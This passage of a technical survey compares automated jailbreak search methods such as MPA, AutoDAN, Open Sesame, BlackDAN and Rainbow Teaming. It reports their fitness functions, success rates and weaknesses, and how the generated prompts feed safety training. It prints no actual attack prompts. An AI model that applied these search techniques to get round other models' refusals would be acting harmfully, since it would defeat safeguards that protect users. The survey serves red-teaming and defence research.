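After five visits in total, the PUCT values at the root are 1.69 for A, 2.01 for B and 1.11 for C, so the next attempt goes to B. B and C have each been tried once and failed, so B's value is higher than C's only because its prior is higher.

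MPA passes the full score back to the root, regardless of path length. By contrast, GPTFuzzer reduces the reward for long lineages, and MACE multiplies it by 0.96 for each step.

MPA stops at the first success, so every score it passes back through the tree comes from a failed attempt. For each request, the search can use only comparisons between failures, which makes it unusually dependent on signals that distinguish between them.

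### Results under a cap of 100 attempts

Wu and colleagues compared MPA with other methods on the same 50 AdvBench requests, capping each search at 100 attempts. The table shows the share of requests on which each method succeeded, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPA | 100% (15.64) | 100% (5.06) | 100% (3.12) | 98% (20.40) |
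| MPA without the prior | 58% (53.30) | 88% (17.44) | 98% (5.56) | 70% (50.10) |
| PAIR | 74% (43.60) | 84% (31.32) | 100% (6.10) | 96% (21.58) |
| TAP | 4% (97.84) | 80% (36.66) | 100% (8.12) | 64% (54.50) |
| Random search from a known suffix | 100% (3.94) | 12% (89.92) | 100% (3.12) | 8% (96.10) |
| Random search from scratch | 20% (89.30) | 10% (94.66) | 100% (6.00) | 8% (95.38) |

The averages count each failed request as 100 attempts, so they mix speed with reliability. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) separates the two by also reporting averages over successful requests only, and over requests that both methods solved. On Llama-3-8B, leaving out PAIR's failures cuts its average from 43.60 to about 24, still more than MPA's 15.64. On GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives about 19 attempts for MPA and 18 for PAIR, so MPA's advantage there comes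 entirely from solving one more request out of 50.

Mistral-7B says little about which method is best, since nearly everything worked on it.

Random search is much simpler than the other methods. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a prompt. It changes a few of these tokens at random and keeps the change if the target becomes more likely to open its answer with agreement. On Llama-3-8B, Wu and colleagues started from a suffix that Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found, so the average of 3.94 attempts leaves out the work of finding it. Wu and colleagues found their own suffixes for Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini, which did not work nearly as well.

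The 100-query cap also affects the comparison. Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted their attack to each target and allowed up to 10,000 steps. They reached 100% on Llama-3-8B and on Gemma-7B, an older model than the one Wu and colleagues attacked. The cap may also have limited TAP, whose first four rounds use all 100 queries (4, 16, 40 and 40) if each attempt is one query and the evaluator deletes nothing as off-topic. The results therefore don't show which method would do best with a larger budget.

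Attempts also take different amounts of work. Every MPA attempt involves an attacker model, the target and a judge, whereas random search only edits tokens and queries the target. On Llama-3-8B, Wu and colleagues recorded running times of 2,338 seconds for MPA, 5,460 for PAIR and 100 for random search from the known suffix. On GPT-4o-mini, PAIR took 1,600 seconds and MPA took 1,719.

### How far to trust the comparison

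MPA's results were stable across two sets of requests. On the second set, the 100 requests of MaliciousInstruct, it succeeded on 97% to 99% against all four targets. PAIR and TAP varied far more. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR fell from 74% on the first set to 10% on the second, while TAP rose from 4% to 64%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the attacker model's unreliable use of earlier attempts. TAP's 4% is a poor guide to the method in general, because TAP beat PAIR on every model in Mehrotra and colleagues' main test, which covered nine models without an added safety filter.

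Li and Song retested the same methods on Llama-3-8B, with different requests and judges and a cap of 50 attempts. Their success rate is the average of the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase and the share that GPT-4o judged harmful. MPA scored 63.3%, PAIR 14.4% and TAP 15.3%. ProAdvPrompter, which trains a model to write suffixes, scored 82.8%. MPA therefore kept its lead over the two simpler methods when another team tested it, but did not repeat its perfect score. PAIR also scored only 10.2% on MaliciousInstruct in this test, which suggests that its 74% was the unusual result.

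Another weakness of the original comparison is that GPT-4o-mini both guided MPA and judged whether MPA had succeeded. When GPT-4o-mini was also the target, it judged its own answers.

### What the prior contributes

Removing the prior lowered MPA's success rate from 100% to 58% on Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 70% on GPT-4o-mini. The reduced version kept the tree, visit counts and list of ten rewrites, but it did worse than PAIR's simple loop on those two targets and only 4 points better on Gemma-2-9B. Most of MPA's advantage seems to come from reading the refusal probability.

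The prior affected whether a request succeeded more than how quickly it did. Without it, the requests that succeeded on Llama-3-8B still took only about 19 attempts on average, but the other 42% used up the whole budget.

The effect on Llama-3-8B appears even larger on MaliciousInstruct, with a fall from 97% to 20%, but either the 20% or the average of 58.51 attempts that Wu and colleagues give for the reduced version must be wrong. If 80% of the requests failed and each counted as 100 attempts, the average would have to be above 80.

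The experiment also does not measure the tree's own contribution. That would require keeping the prior and replacing the tree with something simpler, such as a flat bandit over the ten types of rewrite. There is reason to doubt that the tree helps much on the easier targets. MPA needed about five attempts on Gemma-2-9B and three on Mistral-7B, so it usually finished before it could have tried all ten types. On Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, 15 to 20 attempts allow one or two visits per type at the root and almost none at deeper levels, which is too few for the averages to guide the search very far.

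*TRAP* (2026) deals with this shortage of data by reusing what it learns from earlier requests. It keeps preferences over the branches of a fixed strategy tree and updates them after each attempt, including across requests, whereas MPA discards its tree when a request ends.

Li and Song's experiments provide stronger evidence that tree search helps. They trained a defender on material produced by the search, so a higher attack success rate against it indicates worse training material. Replacing MACE's prior with a uniform one raised this rate by only 2.9 points, while replacing the tree search with random rewriting raised it by 20.7 points. However, this measures how well the defender learned rather than how often the search succeeded. Random rewriting is also a weaker baseline than PAIR, whose attacker model is given its earlier failures.

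The prior also limits where MPA can work, because it needs token probabilities as well as text, and a provider can withhold them. Wu and colleagues nevertheless call the method black-box. Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run random search on the Claude models of 2024, which did not expose probabilities. They also note that two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models stopped working after the company changed how a setting affected the reported probabilities. If a service returns only text, an attacker would have to run MPA without its prior, and PAIR was then the better choice on two of the four targets.

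### Searching over tokens, and training the rewriter

*Kov* (Moss, 2024) applies tree search to tokens instead of whole rewrites, adding an eight-token suffix to the request. An open model, Vicuna-7B, supplies gradients that suggest which tokens to change, and a tree search looks several changes ahead, because always taking the best single change can lead to a dead end. A second tree search sends the resulting suffixes to a closed model, GPT-3.5, and uses the harmfulness of its answers to decide which suffixes to develop further. Most of the search runs on the open model, so *Kov* needed only ten queries to GPT-3.5.

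Moss tested Kov on just five requests. Against GPT-3.5, Kov succeeded on all five and the gradient method GCG on four. But GPT-3.5 answered three of the five without any suffix, so Kov's search added two successes. Every method failed against GPT-4. Moss suggests that newer models may be more robust to attacks on individual tokens. However, the suffixes used on GPT-4 came from the search against GPT-3.5 and did not transfer, so it is still unknown what a search with feedback from GPT-4 would have found.

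Kov's score was also a weak indicator of success. It averaged the ratings of OpenAI's moderation system over eleven categories, such as hate and violence, so it reflected how harmful a text was but not whether it answered the request.

*Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps MPA's whole-prompt rewrites but trains the model that writes them. Its method, BRT, fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to follow style instructions closely while varying its output, then uses MCTS to choose which prompts to develop. On HarmBench, BRT reached 90.0% against Vicuna-7B, compared with 67.5% for TAP, and 30.5% against Llama-2-7B, compared with 5.0%. On GPT-4 Turbo the two were nearly equal, at 45.1% for BRT and 45.6% for TAP.

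Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system in tests on Vicuna-7B. BRT's success rate fell to 51.8% without fine-tuning and to zero without MCTS. Because the same model answered 20.0% of the requests with no attack, the zero suggests that removing MCTS broke the system. The experiment therefore cannot show how much better MCTS is than a simpler search.

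## Open Sesame and AutoDAN: genetic algorithms for single prompts

GPTFuzzer and MPA grow a tree of prompts, whereas a genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and combines them. Two teams applied genetic algorithms to jailbreaks in the autumn of 2023. *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) evolves a string of meaningless tokens that an attacker can add to any request. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) evolves readable text for one request at a time.

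### Open Sesame: one suffix for many requests

In Open Sesame, each individual in the population is a list of 20, 40 or 60 numbers, and each number stands for a token in the target's vocabulary. The tokens form a suffix to the request, which itself stays the same. The first population is random.

To score a suffix, the program adds it to a request, sends both to the target and compares the answer with that request's reference text, a short agreement to help. A separate embedding model turns each text into a vector, e, and the fitness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

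$$\text{fitness} = \frac{e_{\text{answer}} \cdot e_{\text{reference}}}{\lVert e_{\text{answer}} \rVert \, \lVert e_{\text{reference}} \rVert}$$

The closer the texts are in meaning, the closer the score is to 1. The calculation uses only the target's text, so the attack is black-box. The score also gives partial credit, so a hesitant answer can score higher than a flat refusal, whereas GPTFuzzer's judge would give both 0.

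Lapid and colleagues wanted a single suffix for all requests because the search takes many queries but reusing its result takes one. They scored each suffix by its average result on 50 requests, so 100 generations take 50,000 queries with a population of 10 and 150,000 with a population of 30. The program draws a new set of 50 requests in every generation. This favours suffixes that work on many requests but makes the scores noisy, since a suffix's score can rise or fall just because the new requests are easier or harder.

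Lapid and colleagues evolved the suffixes against Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, using 70% of AdvBench. On the remaining 30%, the suffixes succeeded on 90.7% to 99.7% of requests, depending on the settings. Without a suffix, the rates were 0.6% for Vicuna and 16.3% for Llama-2. Larger populations brought little benefit. With 20-token suffixes and the best embedding model, the rate on Llama-2 was 99.4% for populations of 10, 20 and 30.

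These figures probably overstate the attack's success. Llama-2 appeared easier to attack than Vicuna, although Yu and colleagues found it far more resistant. The scoring may explain this. An answer counted as a success if it began with a set phrase and contained no standard refusal, even if the rest didn't answer the request. The models had also been told to begin with that phrase whenever they knew the answer. In one published example, the target agrees to a dangerous request and then starts discussing agricultural pests.

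### One generation, worked through

Suppose a population has four candidates with four parts each. In Open Sesame a part would be a token, and in AutoDAN it could be a sentence. The fitness scores are invented.

| Candidate | Parts | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A | a1 a2 a3 a4 | 0.60 |
| B | b1 b2 b3 b4 | 0.40 |
| C | c1 c2 c3 c4 | 0.30 |
| D | d1 d2 d3 d4 | 0.10 |

The program first copies the best candidate, A, unchanged into the next generation, which leaves three places to fill. This is called elitism, and it protects the best result so far.

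1. Selection: the program draws two candidates at random and makes the fitter one a parent. Lapid and colleagues used this method, known as tournament selection. Say it draws B and D, then A and C. The parents are B and A.
2. Crossover: it cuts both parents after the second part and swaps the ends, which gives b1 b2 a3 a4 and a1 a2 b3 b4. Another pair of draws picks C and A. The program cuts them after the first part and keeps one child, c1 a2 a3 a4.
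3. Mutation: it replaces one part of one child with something new, so a1 a2 b3 b4 becomes a1 x2 b3 b4.
4. Evaluation: it scores the three children.

| New population | Origin | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| a1 a2 a3 a4 | A, unchanged | 0.60 |
| b1 b2 a3 a4 | B and A | 0.50 |
| a1 x2 b3 b4 | A and B, with a mutation | 0.70 |
| c1 a2 a3 a4 | C and A | 0.20 |

The average fitness has risen from 0.35 to 0.50, and one child has scored higher than both its parents. We can't tell from the scores whether the crossover or the mutation was responsible.

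Variety has also fallen. Only nine of the original 16 parts are left, and D has disappeared because the weakest candidate can never win a tournament against a different one. If d3 would have worked well with a1, the search can now find it only through a lucky mutation. Small populations lose variety quickly in this way, and then the search stalls.

### AutoDAN: choosing sentences and words

A filter can easily catch random tokens by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Liu and colleagues wanted prompts that read like normal prose, so they started with a template that people had already written and shared, then used GPT-4 to rewrite it several times to fill the first population.

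The template also narrows the search, since almost all possible texts are useless as jailbreaks and this one had already worked as one. It should also make crossover less likely to produce a broken prompt, because every candidate is a version of the same text, and the third sentence of one usually serves the same purpose as the third sentence of another.

AutoDAN searches at two levels. At the upper level, it chooses which sentences a prompt contains. The best tenth of the population passes to the next generation unchanged. AutoDAN then picks parents from the population according to fitness, and about half of the pairs swap sentences at up to five points. GPT-4 rewrites each resulting prompt with a probability of 1%.

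At the lower level, AutoDAN chooses which words a sentence uses. It gives each word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then averages this with the word's previous score to smooth out sudden changes. A word that appears in prompts scoring −2 and −4 gets −3, and if its previous score was −5, its new score is −4. High-scoring words tend to replace their synonyms in other prompts. This assigns credit crudely, because a useless word scores well if it appears in a good prompt.

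The program makes five rounds of word changes for each round of sentence changes and stops after 100 iterations, or earlier if the target's answer contains no refusal phrase. Liu and colleagues do not give the population size.

### Why AutoDAN needs probabilities

AutoDAN's fitness is the log-probability that the target would begin its answer with a chosen opening, r, made up of k tokens:

$$S(p) = \log P(r_1, \ldots, r_k \mid p) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(r_j \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{j-1})$$

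For example, an opening might have four tokens. After one prompt, the target gives the first token a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.9, so the whole opening has a probability of 0.0073 and the fitness is −4.92. A second prompt raises the first token's probability to 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged, so the opening's probability is 0.036 and the fitness is −3.31. The target would almost certainly refuse both times, but the log-probability, like the prior in MPA, shows that the second prompt came closer.

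AutoDAN's selection rule turns these scores back into probabilities, so the second prompt is five times as likely as the first to become a parent.

Like MPA's prior, this number can't be obtained from a service that returns only text. A service that lists the few most likely tokens may still omit the one AutoDAN needs. In practice, AutoDAN therefore needs a copy of the model, even though it uses no gradients.

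### AutoDAN's results

Liu and colleagues attacked three small open models with all 520 AdvBench requests. The table gives the share of requests answered without a refusal phrase, and the range of average perplexities across the three models.

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human template, unchanged | 34.2% | 36.2% | 2.3% | 23 |
| GCG | 97.1% | 98.1% | 45.4% | 459 to 1,532 |
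| AutoDAN, sentences only | 97.3% | 98.3% | 56.2% | 37 to 40 |
| AutoDAN, sentences and words | 97.7% | 98.5% | 60.8% | 39 to 54 |

AutoDAN improves on the gradient method GCG most clearly in readability. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Llama-2 to zero and did not affect AutoDAN's. When GPT-4 rather than a keyword list judged the answers, searching over words as well as sentences helped only on Llama-2 (65.6% against 58.5%). On the other two models, it did slightly worse than searching over sentences alone.

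The evolved prompts also worked on requests they were not made for. Liu and colleagues tried each prompt on the next 20 requests in the list, and the prompts succeeded about 80% of the time on Vicuna and Guanaco and 28% of the time on Llama-2.

The prompts worked less reliably on other models. Those evolved on Llama-2 succeeded on 65.8% of requests against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but on fewer than 1% against GPT-4. Even 65.8% is modest, since the best human-written template that Shen and colleagues tested had worked on nearly every question with the same version of GPT-3.5.

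To see where the gains came from, Liu and colleagues added the parts of AutoDAN one at a time:

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, starting from a plain prompt | 27.3% | 838 s |
| + human template | 41.5% | 767 s |
| + rewriting by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 723 s |
| + search over words | 60.8% | 715 s |

The template alone succeeded only 2.3% of the time on Llama-2, but starting the search from it added 14 points. GPT-4's rewriting added about 15, probably mostly by making the first population more varied, since the mutation rate was only 1%. A separate test on 100 requests supports this, with a 51% success rate when GPT-4 wrote the first population and 33% when it was made by swapping synonyms. The two-level hierarchy, the most original part of the design, added less than 5 points, although it was added last, when there was less room for improvement.

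Liu and colleagues ran Llama-2 without a system prompt. They found that the genetic algorithm did poorly against a robust system prompt, and compared the problem to a vanishing gradient. Presumably every candidate scores so low in that case that the differences between them do little to guide the search.

### When one score is not enough

Open Sesame and AutoDAN both optimise a proxy for jailbreak success. Open Sesame scores a prompt by how closely the model's whole answer resembles agreement, but doesn't consider whether the prompt is readable. AutoDAN scores only the answer's opening for agreement, so the score does not fall if the rest of the answer is off topic.

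A program could add a relevance score and combine the two, but someone would have to decide in advance how much each counts. Consider five prompts with invented scores:

| Prompt | Harmfulness of answer | Relevance of answer | Pareto rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |

With equal weights, C wins with an average of 0.60. If harmfulness counts for four-fifths, A wins with 0.76.

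Pareto ranking avoids choosing weights. One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$p \text{ dominates } q \iff f_i(p) \ge f_i(q) \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } f_j(p) > f_j(q) \text{ for some } j$$

C dominates E because it is better on both. Nothing dominates A, B, C or D, so these four form the first front, and E goes in the second. The algorithm fills the next generation from the first front, then the second, and so on.

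If a front has more prompts than there are places, NSGA-II, the standard algorithm of this kind, prefers prompts that sit far from their neighbours. It measures this with the crowding distance:

$$d(p) = \sum_i \frac{f_i^{\text{next}} - f_i^{\text{prev}}}{f_i^{\max} - f_i^{\min}}$$

This distance is the sum, over the objectives, of the gap between the prompt's two neighbours on the front divided by the front's range. With three places for four prompts, the algorithm keeps the two ends, A and D. B's distance is 0.4/0.7 + 0.5/0.7, or 1.29, and C's is 0.6/0.7 + 0.6/0.7, or 1.71. C takes the third place because its distance is larger, and the algorithm drops B, which is nearly the same compromise as A.

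Candidates on a Pareto front make different trade-offs between objectives, but they may still use the same kind of attack. Dong and colleagues point out that diverse behaviour is a separate aim, which methods such as Rainbow Teaming pursue by keeping an archive of different prompts.

### BlackDAN: harmful and relevant

*BlackDAN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies NSGA-II to jailbreak prompts with two objectives. One is the log-probability that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labels the target's answer unsafe. The other is the cosine similarity between the answer and the harmful question. *BlackDAN* also claims stealth in its abstract, but no fitness function measures it.

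Taking the probability from the classifier removes AutoDAN's main restriction, because the target only has to return text. The score still changes gradually. Crossover swaps sentences between prompts, and mutation replaces a word with a synonym.

The results on AdvBench depend heavily on the judge. The table also shows PAIR, the simple refinement loop, as Wang and colleagues ran it.

| Target | BlackDAN, keywords | BlackDAN, GPT-4 as judge | PAIR, keywords | PAIR, GPT-4 as judge |
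|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 95.4% | 93.8% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 97.5% | 96.0% | 62.1% | 41.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 44.8% | 51.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 48.1% | 30.0% |

On GPT-4, more than half of BlackDAN's apparent successes no longer count under the stricter judge, and PAIR scores slightly higher. The relevance objective was meant to prevent such empty answers, but similarity to the question is a weak test because an answer can repeat the question's subject and vocabulary without helping.

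It is also unclear how much the second objective added. With harmfulness as the only objective, BlackDAN reached 93.1% on Llama-2, 2.3 points below the two-objective version. Showing the classifier the question as well as the answer made a bigger difference, since without the question the rate was 80.4%. The target model is uncertain too, because the list of models names the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, while one results table names the chat version.

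### EvoJail: effective and fluent

EvoJail, the system Hong, Wang and colleagues present in *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026), has a different pair of objectives, a high attack success rate and low perplexity in the target's answer. Each candidate is a procedure for transforming requests, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, performs mutation and crossover. The search runs for 20 iterations with a population of 10.

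Hong and colleagues compare whole fronts using hypervolume, the share of the space of possible scores that a front dominates. For the five prompts above, A covers 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. B adds 0.08, C adds 0.20 and D adds 0.04, for a total of 0.50. E adds nothing, because C already covers its area.

EvoJail had the highest hypervolume in 15 of 18 tests, which covered Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. It lost the other three, all on GPT-4.1 nano, to the same hand-designed method. When Hong and colleagues pooled the best candidates and tried them on two sets of new requests, EvoJail stayed well ahead on Llama-2 (0.762 against 0.340 for the next best on one set) but lost to that method on both sets for GPT-4.1 nano. Evolution therefore helped most where existing hand-made attacks were weak.

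The second objective also rewards polite refusals, because they are very fluent and so have low perplexity. Hong and colleagues also treat low perplexity as a sign of stealth, but they measure it on the answer, which reveals little about whether a filter would notice the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 both designed the attacks and judged their success, so some candidates may score well only because they suit that judge.

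### Later tests of AutoDAN

Early success rates are hard to compare because Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work, including AutoDAN's. In later comparisons with other methods, AutoDAN's results varied enormously with the target model. In the 2025 paper that introduced MPA, it succeeded on 98% of requests against Mistral-7B and 10% against Llama-3-8B. The Llama figure is more informative because nearly every method succeeded on Mistral. However, it may be too low if the cap of 100 attempts counted single prompts, since AutoDAN scores a whole population of prompts in every iteration.

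AutoDAN was less successful against models with added defences. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that it succeeded on 0.4%, 0.0%, 29.6% and 0.0% of 240 HarmBench requests against four such models. On the first two, it did worse than a baseline in which a language model writes prompts without search (1.7% and 3.8%). People using several messages succeeded on more than half of the requests against each model.

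AutoDAN's successors moved away from evolving one template. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) uses an agent that discovers its own attack strategies, and it reached attack success rates of 60.5% to 62.6% on Llama-3-8B under HarmBench's scoring. The requests and judge differ from those in the MPA comparison, but the gap suggests that Llama-3-8B was hard for AutoDAN in particular. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025) extends that agent and tests it on newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini.

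It is unclear how much of these results comes from evolutionary search itself. Dong and colleagues note that studies often change the representation, fitness function, feedback and query budget at once, and they call for controlled comparisons with other black-box searches.

### Suffix evolution in 2026

*GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) returned to Open Sesame's design, evolving one suffix for all requests with a population of 10 over 100 generations. It scored each suffix on 20 requests, so a search took about 20,000 queries. An answer containing a refusal phrase scores −1. Any other answer scores its similarity to the harmful answer the attacker wants, minus its similarity to a standard refusal. Open Sesame's fitness function has neither the fixed penalty nor the subtraction.

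They also tried two kinds of starting population, one of random tokens and one of sentences that a language model had built from common words. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that scored at least 0.6.

| Suffix | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 92.9% |
| Evolved on Llama | 17.8% | 89.0% |
| Evolved on Qwen | 13.8% | 91.6% |
| Started from random tokens | 12.0% | 89.7% |
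| Started from sentences | 19.6% | 90.9% |

On Llama, the best suffix roughly tripled the success rate but still failed on four out of five requests. Starting the search from sentences worked better than starting from random tokens, as starting from a human template did for AutoDAN. Shortening the suffix lowered the success rate from 18.4% to 13.2%. On Qwen, every suffix made the attack slightly worse. Anifer and colleagues used the base version of that model, which already answered nearly every request, so the search could barely improve the success rate.

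Better safety training alone cannot explain the fall from Open Sesame's 99% to under 20%, because the models, budgets and definitions of success all differ. GAS-Leak-LLM's own figures may even be slightly too high, because Anifer and colleagues tested the suffixes on all 520 requests, including those that had guided the search, and used the same score for the search and the test. Lapid and colleagues kept their test requests separate.

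## Rainbow Teaming and RedDarwin: evolving a collection of attacks

A genetic algorithm returns one best prompt, usually along with close variants of it. That suits an attacker who needs only one working prompt, but a developer repairing a model needs to find as many different weaknesses as possible, and a search for the best prompt tends to find the same weakness repeatedly.

Suppose a target has two weaknesses. Early prompts score 0.6 if they exploit the first and 0.3 if they exploit the second. The search takes most of its parents from the first group, so most of the children also exploit the first weakness, and some of them score 0.7 or 0.8. Soon they fill the population, and the last prompt that exploits the second weakness drops out, even if a few more changes would have raised its score to 0.9. A new search will often end the same way, because the first weakness is still easier to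 find.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, observed that evolutionary algorithms tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions, even with measures to keep the population varied. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best solution of each kind instead of only the best overall.

### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites users choose a performance measure and a few features that should vary across solutions. For a robot, performance could be speed, and the features could be height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid, and the program looks for the fastest robot in each cell, such as tall and heavy or tall and light.

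In each iteration, the program picks a stored solution at random, changes it, and measures the performance and features of the result, x′. The features determine which cell z it belongs to. If e is the current occupant of that cell and f is performance, the rule is

$$x' \text{ enters cell } z \iff z \text{ is empty or } f(x') > f(e).$$

A new solution competes only with the one already in its cell, so a slow, heavy robot survives unless the search finds a faster heavy one. The grid keeps the best solution in each cell, even one that a Pareto front would drop because another solution is better on every objective.

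Weak solutions can also lead to strong ones. Here is a small grid of prompts with invented scores:

| | Style 1 | Style 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Topic 2 | 0.4 | empty |

The program changes the topic of the prompt that scores 0.3, and the new prompt scores 0.2. The new prompt fills the empty cell, although it is the worst in the grid. Later, the program changes that prompt's style, and the result scores 0.6, which beats the 0.4 in the cell for topic 2 and style 1. A population that kept only the three best prompts would have discarded the prompt that scored 0.2 and never reached the one that scored 0.6. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

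### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Their grid, which they call an archive, has ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, so it holds up to 100 prompts. A language model writes the first ones from scratch. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Sampling: the program picks a stored prompt at random as the parent. It separately picks a destination cell, favouring cells whose prompts have done poorly so far.
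2. Mutation: a language model, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the destination's category of harm and once to fit its style. If the result is too similar to the parent in wording, the program discards it.
3. Query: the program sends the new prompt to the target.
4. Comparison: a judge, also Llama 2 70B, compares the answer with the one that the destination's occupant drew, and decides which is more unsafe. It votes several times with the order swapped, because a model may favour whichever answer it reads first.
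5. Replacement: if the new prompt wins, it takes over the cell. Otherwise the program discards it.

The original MAP-Elites measures a solution's features after creating it. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first, which removes the need for a classifier and prevents the rewriting model from skipping whole categories. But the loop does not check whether the new prompt fits its cell, so a prompt filed under one style may rely on another.

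The judge compares answers instead of scoring them, partly because scores have a maximum. Once the occupant reaches it, no new prompt can score higher, but a comparison can still show which of two very unsafe answers is worse.

### What the archive contained

Samvelyan and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations of Rainbow Teaming against each of four small open models, then had GPT-4 judge the answers. About 92% of the prompts in the finished archives elicited unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The rate was at least 90% for the larger versions of Llama 2.

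These rates are not comparable with those for AutoDAN or MPA, which had to get answers to requests from a fixed list. Rainbow Teaming writes its own requests, and any request in the right category will do, so the search can settle on ones that the target is more likely to answer. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested it on the 100 specific behaviours in JailbreakBench, with ten prompts for each. It succeeded on 41 behaviours according to the classifier Llama Guard, but on only seven according to JailbreakBench's own classifier. PAIR, with the same model writing its prompts, succeeded on 11 and one respectively. Samvelyan and colleagues concede that their method is resource-intensive and poorly suited to specific requests, and argue that this also makes it less useful for malicious purposes.

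Reusing stored prompts helped the search. Rainbow Teaming beat a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that mutated prompts only within their own cells. When the same algorithm searched for trivia questions that a model would answer wrongly, ignoring earlier questions lowered the average fitness from 0.91 to 0.79 and left 10% of the cells empty instead of 3%.

However, a full grid can still contain many similar prompts. Without the filter that discards near-copies of the parent, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had reused a few effective prompts in many cells.

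The prompts also worked on other models, but on average only about half as often as on the model they were evolved against. Prompts evolved against Llama 3 succeeded 66% of the time on GPT-4o, while those evolved against Mistral succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama 2.

### Training a model on the prompts

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether such an archive helps a defender. They filled 15 archives with a total of 1,500 prompts that attack Llama 2 7B. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,200 of these prompts, each paired with a safe refusal, and kept the other 300 for testing.

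| Test, judged by GPT-4 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 prompts kept for testing | 92% | 0.3% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |

The 0.3% measures resistance to prompts from the same kind of search that produced the training data. Against an attacker who searches again, the figure is 39%, over 100 times higher. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests fell by less than one percentage point.

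Samvelyan and colleagues expected that alternating between search and training would lower the rate further. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used Rainbow Teaming, among other methods, to generate safety training data for Llama 3.

OpenAI has since taken the alternation much further, using reinforcement learning instead of an evolutionary archive. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker model against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time. They used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, mainly to resist prompt injection. As in Rainbow Teaming, variety matters because a defender trained on a limited set of attacks can overfit to their patterns, so an attacker that settles on one style is less useful for training.

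### RainbowPlus: many prompts in each cell

Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell and throws away the rest, including some that work. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, keep every prompt whose fitness exceeds 0.6. The fitness is the probability that a judge model labels the target's answer unsafe:

$$f(x') = P(\text{judge labels the answer to } x' \text{ unsafe})$$

Scoring works better than pairwise comparison when a cell holds many prompts, because it takes fewer judgements. Comparing 20 new prompts with each of the 50 already there would take 1,000 judgements, while scoring the new prompts takes 20.

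Dang and colleagues ran both methods for 1,000 iterations on four small open models, starting from six sets of harmful questions. The table shows the range across these six sets. To compare the methods on equal terms, they also scored a reduced version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the best prompt in each cell.

| Target | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, all prompts | RainbowPlus, best in each cell |
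|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36–47% | 70–76% | 82–90% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3–14% | 40–87% | 66–91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29–32% | 79–87% | 90–94% |
| Ministral 8B | 54–64% | 87–89% | 96–97% |

Rainbow Teaming did much worse here than in its original tests, where it reached about 92% on Llama 3 8B. One likely reason is that a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts instead of a 70-billion-parameter one. RainbowPlus generated up to 20 candidates per iteration. If Rainbow Teaming tested only one, as in its original design, some of RainbowPlus's gain comes from trying more prompts.

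RainbowPlus finished with 6,370 to 10,418 prompts per target, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming, but it did not necessarily find 100 times as many weaknesses. Dang and colleagues measured variety only on the version with one prompt per cell, and on most targets it was about the same as Rainbow Teaming's.

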